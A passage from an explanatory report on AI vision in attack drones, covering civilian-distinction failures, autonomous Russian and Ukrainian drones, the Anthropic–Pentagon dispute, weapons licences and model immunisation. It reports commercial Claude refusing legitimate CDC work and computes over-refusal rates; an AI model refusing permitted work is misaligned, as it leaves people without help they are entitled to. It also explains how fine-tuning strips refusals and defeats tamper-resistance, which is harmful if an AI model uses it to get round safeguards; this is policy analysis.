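| Person, 0.91 | A farmer is carrying a long tool | The farmer is a civilian |
| Truck, 0.88 | An army truck is taking wounded soldiers to hospital | The truck may have legal protection as medical transport |
| Tank, 0.94 | A tank is standing beside an apartment block | Families are inside the building |
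| Tank, 0.94 | A tank burned out last week | An attack would achieve nothing |

Today's detectors struggle with even the simplest of these distinctions. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says that drone software can tell a tank from a human, but not a soldier from a civilian or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Her assessment is reported in DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, a summary of reporting by the Kyiv Independent.

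Developers could train a detector to recognise some relevant signs, such as raised hands or a red cross on a vehicle. Proportionality is harder to judge because much of the necessary information isn't in the picture. The families may be indoors, and the military value of destroying the tank depends on what both armies plan to do next. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, even correctly identifying a propane tank would have revealed nothing about the people sheltering nearby.

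People can make part of the judgement before launch by limiting where the drone searches and what it looks for. Far out at sea, recognising a warship may be almost enough. In a town, a bus can pull up next to the target after launch. Human pilots also misjudge what they see, often on poor video, and some ignore the law. But a pilot who notices the bus can still break off the attack.

### The sceptics and what armies fielded later

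In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. It cited footage of a Russian Lancet that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested vision-guided drones for almost two years said the drones also had trouble following moving targets. Both armies had turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable, resist jamming and don't need a vision model.

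The same assessment contained evidence that Russia was already using drones that selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. The description closely matches the V2U.

DroneXL's article, apparently from late 2025, attributes the lack of full autonomy to the limited computing power a small drone can carry. This explains the absence of large models well, but not the absence of simple target selection, since a small detector and a rule for ranking its detections can run on a $249 computer. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that mass deployment was "nowhere in sight".

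Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, pointed out that Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years without producing a car that people could be sure of. But armies don't need a drone to be as reliable as a car. They already use large numbers of piloted drones that usually miss.

Steckler's August 2026 paper for Carnegie reports that the best detectors on small computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, a smaller loss than night or fog caused in *FlyAwareV2*. Steckler also writes that "all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot", which is hard to reconcile with the V2Us found without any radio link in autumn 2025. The statement could still be true if "pilot" includes someone who only programs the route before launch, but that person can't correct the software's choice of target.

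Ukrainian forces have also reported more autonomy than the statement allows. Soldiers from the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could pick out a target, lock onto it and strike with or without a pilot (Найдьонова, 2026, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*). The drones come from Swift Beat, a company linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* lists Russia's Geran-4, unveiled in 2026, as a drone that finds and strikes targets on its own.

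Battlefield success is weaker evidence about vision models. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) credits another Swift Beat drone, the Hornet, with helping Ukraine seize the initiative in strikes far behind the front. But a cheap drone with a 150-kilometre range could be useful even if a person chose every target. The institute attributes Ukraine's wider gains to several causes, including better planning.

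The shortage of training data may ease. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. However, Bondar says much of Ukraine's combat footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and a model trained on Ukrainian fields may do worse in a desert or a foreign city.

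Overall, the sceptics' doubts about reliability have held up better than their expectations about use. Armies deploy drones they find useful, and they may find a drone useful even if it often attacks the wrong thing.

### Which armies the failures deter

An army that wants to spare civilians has good reason to have a person choose the targets. According to DroneXL, Ukraine doesn't let its long-range drones select their own targets because the drones spend so much time over Russian cities and other civilian areas.

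For an army that doesn't mind such errors, the main cost is wasted drones. If an autonomous drone costs $1,000 and one attack in three hits the right kind of object, each correct hit costs $3,000, compared with about $50,000 for a single Lancet. The people hit in the other two attacks suffer most of the harm from the errors. CSIS found that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

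Even an army indifferent to civilians will worry about its own troops. Near the front, the software could mistake a friendly vehicle for a target, and it can't reliably tell the two sides' soldiers apart. This risk largely disappears over an enemy city. Such an army may therefore find unreliable target selection most attractive where it endangers the most civilians.

Fixing some of these failures requires better sensors, because even a better model can't recover a person the camera failed to record. A more capable model might help with failures that concern context, such as whether a tank has already burned out or a soldier is surrendering. It would probably matter most to the armies that now hold back from using these models because of errors.

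## Refusals, usage policies and military contracts

A model that can judge context well would probably run on its developer's servers, at least for now, so the developer could restrict what armies and other customers do with it. These restrictions work when a request shows what the customer intends, or when the customer wants that particular model enough to accept the developer's terms. Neither condition holds for a small detector running on a drone.

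### How a hosted model's restrictions work

Developers train a chatbot to refuse by showing it examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. They also include similar but harmless requests paired with normal answers, so that the model learns to tell the two apart. For instance, a chatbot should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour's dog, but it should tell a dog owner which garden plants are poisonous. The same list of plants might answer both requests, which differ only in their stated purpose.

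Developers can also run classifiers alongside the chatbot. These are separate models that score text for signs of a prohibited use. One classifier can check the request, and another can check the answer as the chatbot generates it. If a score passes a threshold, the software can block the exchange or flag it for review. The commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

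In account monitoring, a provider reviews a customer's requests together. One question about poisonous plants means little, but it may suggest a plan to poison an animal if the same customer also asks how long a poison takes to work and when vets are closed. The provider can then warn the customer or close the account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may revoke access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. After a ban, the customer still has any code or labelled pictures the model has already produced.

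All these methods need evidence of purpose, either in the request or in what the provider knows about the customer.

### Why a detector cannot refuse

An ordinary detector receives only a picture, which at the usual size is a grid of about 1.2 million numbers. None of these numbers records who is flying the drone or why. The weights stay fixed while the detector runs, so its output depends only on the picture:

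Boxes and scores = f(picture)

If an insurer and a soldier give the same detector the same picture of a truck, both get the same bounding box. To serve one and refuse the other, the detector would need some input that differs between them. The picture may contain hints of military use, such as a burning building, but firefighters fly drones over burning buildings too. A text prompt adds little, since both users would type "truck".

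A developer could leave military vehicles out of the training images. The detector would then fail to label a tank for anyone, including a charity mapping wreckage after a war. This would be a missing ability rather than a refusal, and fine-tuning could add it. COCO's 80 classes already include trucks but not tanks.

### Requests with civilian and military uses

A chatbot has more information than a detector because it receives requests in words, but the words may not reveal the purpose. A film-maker might ask for code that keeps a cyclist in the middle of a drone's picture. Code for following a vehicle does almost the same thing, because the program uses the position of a box regardless of what is inside it. A request to label trucks in aerial photographs could come from a traffic planner or an arms company. Such requests are much harder to classify than a question about a warhead.

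The low base rate of military requests makes sorting harder, just as it does for a detector searching for a rare object. Suppose a provider receives a million requests for help with tracking software, and 100 of them are for weapons. A classifier flags 90 percent of the weapons requests and 1 percent of the others:

Weapons requests flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

Other requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

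Share of flags that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Blocking every flagged request would turn away about 111 legitimate requests for each weapons request. The numbers are illustrative and depend on the weapons requests containing clues to their purpose. If those requests read exactly like legitimate ones, the classifier would flag both at the same rate. At a rate of 1 percent, it would flag one weapons request and 9,999 legitimate ones.

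Mistaken refusals also happen in practice. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The court's order doesn't describe the prompts, but questions about dangerous diseases can easily resemble questions about biological weapons. The prompts alone could not establish that the use was legitimate, but knowing who the customer was helped, and Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

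### What the developers' policies prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the weapons clause from a version updated on 11 May 2026. The clause forbids users to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons" and other systems designed to harm people, or to "design or develop weaponization and delivery processes for the deployment of weapons".

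OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective from 29 October 2025, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). National security and intelligence work also requires OpenAI's prior approval, according to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies* page.

OpenAI's clause is broader than Anthropic's because it covers any procurement of weapons, not just illegal acquisition, and explicitly covers their use. Both clauses would prohibit designing an attack drone, even for a lawful arms manufacturer without a special agreement. Neither mentions object detection or tracking, so whether a request for tracking code breaks the rules depends on what the code is for.

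Google and Meta have loosened their positions on military work. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons. That pledge had applied to the company rather than its customers. Meta's 2024 policy for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, lists "military, warfare" among its prohibited uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

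One of Anthropic's rules applies regardless of the customer's purpose. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page, which gives 12 November 2026 as the policy's effective date, customers may not train other AI models on Claude's outputs without permission. On that reading, a grower would need permission to train a leaf detector on Claude's labels, and so would a drone maker. Neither would need Anthropic's permission to use labels from an open-weight model.

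The developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they test for catastrophic risks, give conventional weapons much less attention than their usage policies do. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for help with cyberattacks. None of the three set a threshold for conventional weapons such as armed drones, so a model could become much more useful to a drone maker without triggering extra safeguards under these frameworks. A developer may test whether its chatbot refuses questions about guns or bombs, but that doesn't measure how much the model could help.

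### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Military customers often get different terms than the public does. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but excluded "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

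These exclusions were only contract terms. According to the court's order, Anthropic cannot enforce them technically and cannot see the military's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. Anthropic trains Claude Gov to follow human values and intentions, so the model might decline some requests. But if an officer broke the terms and Claude complied, Anthropic would probably not find out unless somebody told it.

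In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

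Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two laws with separate routes to court, so Anthropic brought two cases:

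| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Early order | 26 March: Lin blocked the government's measures while the case continued | 8 April: the court declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

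At the March hearing, a government lawyer raised the concern that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it objected to a military operation, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). By August, Lin had found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

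Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its views on AI, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The order also cites a 4 March email to Anthropic from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation. Michael wrote it the day after the formal designation and said the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

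The Washington judges were interpreting a different law. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the definition in the other law also covers someone who would "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as focusing on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive acts of subversion. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

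On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

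For now, one designation is void, but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the second law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

### Military control and the reliability of the model

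The Pentagon had a reasonable case for rejecting Anthropic's terms, whatever the merits of the designation. Armies have to plan around their tools, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations to carry out. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception for an excluded use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but having to call for even an occasional exception would be awkward in a war. An officer defending a base against a group of drones, for example, might not have time.

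A model could also refuse in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company intervening. In the majority opinion in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The refusals at the disease agency show that a model can decline legitimate government work. But they came from the commercial version, and testing before deployment should catch at least some such refusals.

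These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Anthropic never disputed the first point, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation by arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. But the Pentagon knew about the two exclusions when it bought Claude, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in place.

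Anthropic's main argument against autonomous weapons was that Claude is not reliable enough. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits reflected the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Claude is very different from small detectors and may not fail in the same way. But a weapon that used Claude to choose targets would still depend on what its cameras recorded, and recognising surrender or weighing harm to civilians would remain difficult.

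Anthropic's argument from reliability weakens as models improve, but the company also told the Pentagon that removing limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values". A more reliable Claude might therefore narrow the disagreement without ending it, particularly over surveillance, where Anthropic also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI can do.

Both sides based their arguments partly on the unpredictability of AI models. Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*, reports that a Justice Department lawyer called them "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This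 opacity is the government's best argument for distrusting Anthropic, but it also supports the company's exclusion of autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon can't test a model well enough to rule out tampering, it will also struggle to establish that the model chooses targets correctly.

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. In a statement the next day, OpenAI listed three "red lines". Two, similar to Anthropic's exclusions, rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

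OpenAI's published contract language is more permissive than the company's red line on weapons. It permits use for all lawful purposes and prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's own rules, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy regulates such weapons without banning them.

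OpenAI also limits use by technical means, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and does not install them on devices such as drones. Cloud hosting wouldn't stop a model from assigning targets to drones that still have a radio link, so the contract terms and safeguards matter more for that use.

OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. This fairly describes Anthropic's position, since it could see and enforce so little. Amodei reportedly told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing what the safeguards block on classified networks.

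Google's Gemini is also replacing Claude on those networks, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. If they followed the order, Google has accepted that wording too, though its contract may contain other limits.

### What contract limits achieve

A contract limit gives a developer influence over customers who would struggle to replace its model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and government agencies later sought access to Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, despite the designation. But by June 2026, the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based infrastructure to other suppliers. Michael said the new systems were causing minimal disruption. He had reason to play down the difficulties, but the pace of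 the switch suggests that Anthropic's terms could delay the Pentagon's plans for months rather than years.

Even while the terms applied, they did not prohibit most targeting work. The American military used Claude through Palantir's Maven system in the war on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The Washington Examiner, citing the Washington Post, reports that Claude identified and prioritised targets as American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Neither exclusion clearly prohibits this if people approve each attack. A contract that excludes autonomous weapons can still allow a model to produce targets faster than people can properly check them.

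The dispute may have influenced norms outside the contract. OpenAI adopted similar red lines, at least in public. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Such support could make it easier for another developer to ask for limits. The designation makes it harder, since Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

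These terms don't bind anyone who uses a different model. Russian developers didn't need Anthropic's permission to put a YOLOv5 network in the V2U, and an American contractor doesn't need it to put a detector in a drone. Anthropic's exclusion can keep Claude itself from choosing targets. It is less clear whether the exclusion would stop an engineer from using Claude to write software for a drone that chooses targets with its own detector and ranking rule. If that engineer worked on a military network, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts.

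## Licences and technical limits on published weights

Developers who publish a model's weights can't see how people use them or close anyone's account, but they can stop publishing new models, attach conditions to the download, or try to build limits into the weights. Websites that host models can add their own rules. None of these measures is known to have stopped an army from obtaining a small detector.

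### Redmon's withdrawal

Joseph Redmon, who invented YOLO, had doubts about its military use well before he gave up the work. The 2018 YOLOv3 paper includes a sarcastic passage with the line "the other people heavily funding vision research are the military" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2018). On 20 February 2020, Redmon wrote on Twitter that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore", according to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*.

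The tweet was part of an argument about whether researchers should judge the consequences of their own work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had just told authors to discuss the wider impact of their papers. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto argued that predicting such effects is a job for specialists. Redmon called this "a really bad argument" and said that nobody would develop facial recognition if enough researchers thought about its risks. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) also reports that Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, replied that Redmon could have used his respected position in the field to raise awareness instead of stopping his research.

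Redmon's reasoning works only if enough researchers make the same choice, and they didn't. Other developers released YOLOv4 two months later, "to the relief of many" in the field, according to Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020). By June, Import AI (2020) was reporting on another version from a new developer. YOLOv5, the detector that CSIS links to Russia's V2U drone, came out after Redmon had left.

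Redmon has since returned to vision research, on a project that relies on a licence instead. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani et al., 2025) presents a family of open-weight models for satellite images, intended for work such as mangrove conservation and food security. Redmon is one of its main authors. The models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the weights under its own licence. That licence forbids military use, according to Jimmy Guerrero of Voxel51, a company that makes software for managing images.

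The licence on the weights doesn't restrict the Ai2 training data, which a Creative Commons licence lets anyone use for any purpose. Guerrero says training the latest version of the Base model takes about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. An army that objected to the licence could probably afford to train a similar model. The model would be little help in steering a drone, since each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, roughly the length of a truck.

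### What licences allow

Most model licences fall into three groups:

| Kind of licence | Example | Are weapons uses allowed? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, used for Qwen3.5 0.8B | Yes | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Copyleft | AGPL-3.0, used for YOLOE-26 | Yes | Share the source code of modified versions under the same licence |
| Use-restricted | Meta's Llama terms, Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) | Depends on the list of banned uses | Avoid the banned uses |

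Ultralytics' copyleft licence, AGPL-3.0, permits military use. Under the licence, a firm that sells a product containing modified Ultralytics software has to offer its buyers the source code. Firms that want to keep their code secret can buy a commercial licence from Ultralytics instead. A drone maker could comply with AGPL-3.0 by giving the code to the army that bought the drones.

Armed forces and their suppliers already use free software. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) give several examples in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* ROS, a widely used set of programs for robots, has a military branch called ROS-M. Ukrainian firms build attack drones with Betaflight, free flight-control software for small drones. The licences of both ROS and Betaflight allow military use.

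Use-restricted licences limit how people may use a model after downloading it. RAIL licences, for instance, combine free access with a list of banned uses. Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* requires anyone who shares a modified model to include the same restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own licence. A grower who fine-tuned such a model on images of diseased leaves and shared the result would have to pass on the restrictions, as would the next person, but this works only if everyone in the chain follows the licence.

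The ImpACT licences cover data and models but not code, which Ai2 releases separately under permissive licences. To train a detector, a developer with plenty of labelled images may need only the code.

### Who could enforce a licence

To enforce a licence, a publisher has to discover the breach, identify who committed it, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. This is easiest with a domestic company, which has an address and something to lose, and whose customers' lawyers may check its licences. But a company that takes licences seriously can choose a detector whose licence allows military work.

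A publisher will find it harder to stop its own government from using the weights. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a copyright owner can sue the US federal government for money but can't get a court order to end the use. The same rule protects contractors who act with the government's consent.

Licences are even harder to enforce against a foreign military. Courts generally won't judge a foreign state's military operations, and a Russian court is unlikely to order the Russian army to remove a detector from its drones. The publisher would also need to identify the user and have evidence that the drone's detector came from the publisher's weights. Nobody has published such evidence for the drones described earlier.

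It is also uncertain whether copyright covers weights, because software sets most of the numbers during training. Without copyright, the publisher would have to enforce the licence as a contract, which binds only people who accepted its terms. Someone who got the file from a friend may never have seen them.

Meta's ban on military use of Llama has worked unevenly. In November 2024, Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban. The same month, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama to develop a model for military use. Righetti and Boulanin list both the American and Chinese militaries among Llama's reported users.

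Meta's exception to its ban on military use of Llama mattered to American contractors, who could be sued or lose government business if they broke the licence, but it made no practical difference to the Chinese researchers, who already had the weights. The original ban had therefore been most effective against the military users Meta was most willing to supply. Llama is a language model, but a ban on military use of a detector would have the same problem.

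### Filtering the training data

A publisher who can't control users might try to release a model that lacks the dangerous ability. One method is to remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Developers have tried this mainly with language models. A chatbot can write letters or computer code without being trained on papers about making viruses more dangerous, so removing them has little effect on ordinary users.

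Even for a narrow subject like this, the protection from filtering may not last. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two language models from an earlier project on biological hazards, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model had seemed to learn the missing subject more slowly during fine-tuning, but this advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the test conditions.

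They also proved that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. A model can lack the dangerous material and still have related knowledge that makes the subject easy to learn. Similarly, a detector trained on tractors and diggers may never have seen a tank, but it has probably learned many of the shapes that make up one.

Filtering is harder for vision models because the pictures that help a detector find military targets are often ordinary ones. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from defence companies and research institutes including the Dutch institute TNO, tested how well detectors trained on civilian pictures work in a military setting in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They grouped the labels in public image collections into two classes, "person" and "vehicle".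 Both COCO and the larger Objects365 had a class for people. COCO also had eight kinds of vehicle, and Objects365 had 26, including heavy trucks, ships and helicopters.

A publisher could delete all pictures of people and vehicles from the training data, but the resulting detector couldn't count traffic or find a missing walker. Deleting only pictures of military vehicles would do less harm to civilian users, but a user could still fine-tune the model to detect those vehicles.

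The civilian detectors were not very good at the military task. Liezenga and colleagues tested them on 3,316 frames of footage from France and Norway showing people, cars, vans, tanks and other armoured vehicles. The best model approached an average precision of 30 percent, even though the test accepted "vehicle" as a correct label for a tank. Further training on civilian drone pictures improved results on footage shot from the air but worsened them on footage shot from the ground. The researchers concluded that developers still need military pictures to build a capable system.

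It may therefore be better to control military images than pretrained weights. The footage in this study belongs to a European defence project, and only its members have access, so an outside drone maker can't download it. But a drone maker can film its own footage, and an army at war collects more every day. Ukraine already offers its defence companies 5 million labelled frames.

### Weights that resist fine-tuning

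Researchers have also tried to make published models difficult to train for a forbidden task while keeping them useful for everything else, an approach they call model immunisation or non-fine-tunable learning. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group developed an early example for vision models, called *SOPHON*.

Before releasing a model, SOPHON's software makes a copy and fine-tunes it on the forbidden task, as a user might. It measures how well the copy has learned, then adjusts the original so that the same training would have worked less well. Next, it trains the original on its normal task to preserve its ability there. The software repeats these steps hundreds of times, trying to make the following quantity as small as possible:

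Quantity = μ × error on the normal task − error on the forbidden task after simulated fine-tuning

The number μ sets how much weight the normal task gets.

In their main test, Deng and colleagues started with a model that recognised ten simple kinds of object. The forbidden task was sorting small pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. They then trained the whole network on the forbidden task, with 20 passes through the training pictures:

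| Starting point | Accuracy on the forbidden task |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7% |
| Ordinary pretrained weights | About 85% |
| Weights protected by SOPHON | 13–15% |

The protected model was barely better than guessing on the forbidden task, so a user would have done better to start from random weights. Its accuracy on the normal task fell only from 99.6 to 96.2 percent. But with different settings and 30 more passes, its accuracy on the forbidden task reached 78.8 percent.

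Deng and colleagues point out that this took about ten times as much effort as training from random weights. That would be a serious obstacle for a very large model, but probably not for a small detector. The fish detectors described earlier took 19 to 42 minutes to train on one graphics processor, so ten times as long would be three to seven hours.

SOPHON did much worse in an independent test. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, compared it with four related methods. Each protected model was supposed to work on one collection of pictures and fail on another with the same kinds of object. The researchers then tried 15 ways of restoring the forbidden ability, using only a tenth of the training pictures. The last column gives the highest accuracy that any of them achieved:

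| Method | Accuracy on permitted pictures | Accuracy on forbidden pictures | Highest accuracy on forbidden pictures after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 88.2% | 65.7% | – |
| NTL | 83.9% | 9.9% | 52.8% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0% | 11.3% | 60.6% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% | 9.9% | 63.7% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% | 10.7% | 63.8% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% | 24.8% | 72.9% |

All five methods worked until somebody trained the model further. SOPHON, the only one designed to resist fine-tuning on the forbidden task, ended up with the highest accuracy on that task. It also lowered accuracy on permitted pictures the most, to almost 19 points below the unprotected model.

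Newer methods have similar weaknesses. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues) tested four of them in November 2026. The tests included recognising 196 models of car, which is closer to vehicle recognition on a drone than SOPHON's animal pictures are. Protection weakened substantially when the fine-tuning differed from what the defenders had simulated. In some cases, a protected model learned the forbidden task at least as quickly as an unprotected one.

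Researchers are still trying to improve the methods. Fine-tuning changes a model step by step in the direction that reduces its error, like walking downhill. One approach reshapes the ground so that the path down is awkward to follow. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can still be fast if the slope is steep where the user starts, and proposes placing the model on nearly flat ground instead.

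None of these evaluations used an object detector. *Patronus* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that earlier work on non-fine-tunable learning focused on simple classification, in which a model assigns one label to a whole image. A detector also has to locate each object, and nobody has shown that the protection would work for detectors.

Even better methods may not give publishers a detector that can learn to recognise diggers but not tanks, or ambulances but not army trucks. These tasks rely on many of the same shapes, so blocking one is likely to damage the other. Even if the protection were perfect, a determined user could still train a detector from random weights or start from an older, unprotected one.

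Further training can remove the refusals that developers have built into open-weight language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The paper found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying harmful fine-tuning before release. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of tests, intended to make comparisons easier, to 21 open-weight language models.

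### Hosting platforms and vetted access

Most people download models and datasets from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites can delete a file or close an account without going to court. Hugging Face also lets publishers ask users to give contact details and accept terms before downloading a file. But a site can act only on the copies it hosts, and a user who has done so can share the file elsewhere.

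Publishers can also state limits when they release data. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) accompanies ForestBelongings, a search-and-rescue image dataset. Its authors released no trained model, blurred visible faces and listed surveillance and autonomous weapons as prohibited uses. The images carry a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, which doesn't itself forbid military use. An army could argue that its use isn't commercial, so much depends on whether the list of prohibited uses is legally binding.

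Righetti, a roboticist at New York University and a Toulouse AI institute, and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, want robotics to adopt some of the checks used in biology. The preprint sites bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers for dangerous biological material before posting them, but robotics has no equivalent. Anyone can upload drone software without assessing its risks. Righetti and Boulanin reject closing research indiscriminately and suggest measures between full openness and secrecy. Each would have limits if applied to a small detector:

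| Proposal | How it would work | Limit for a small detector |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The publisher releases a system in parts and watches for misuse before releasing more | Misuse inside a military drone may never become public |
| Vetted access | Users prove who they are and state their purpose | An approved user can pass on a copy |
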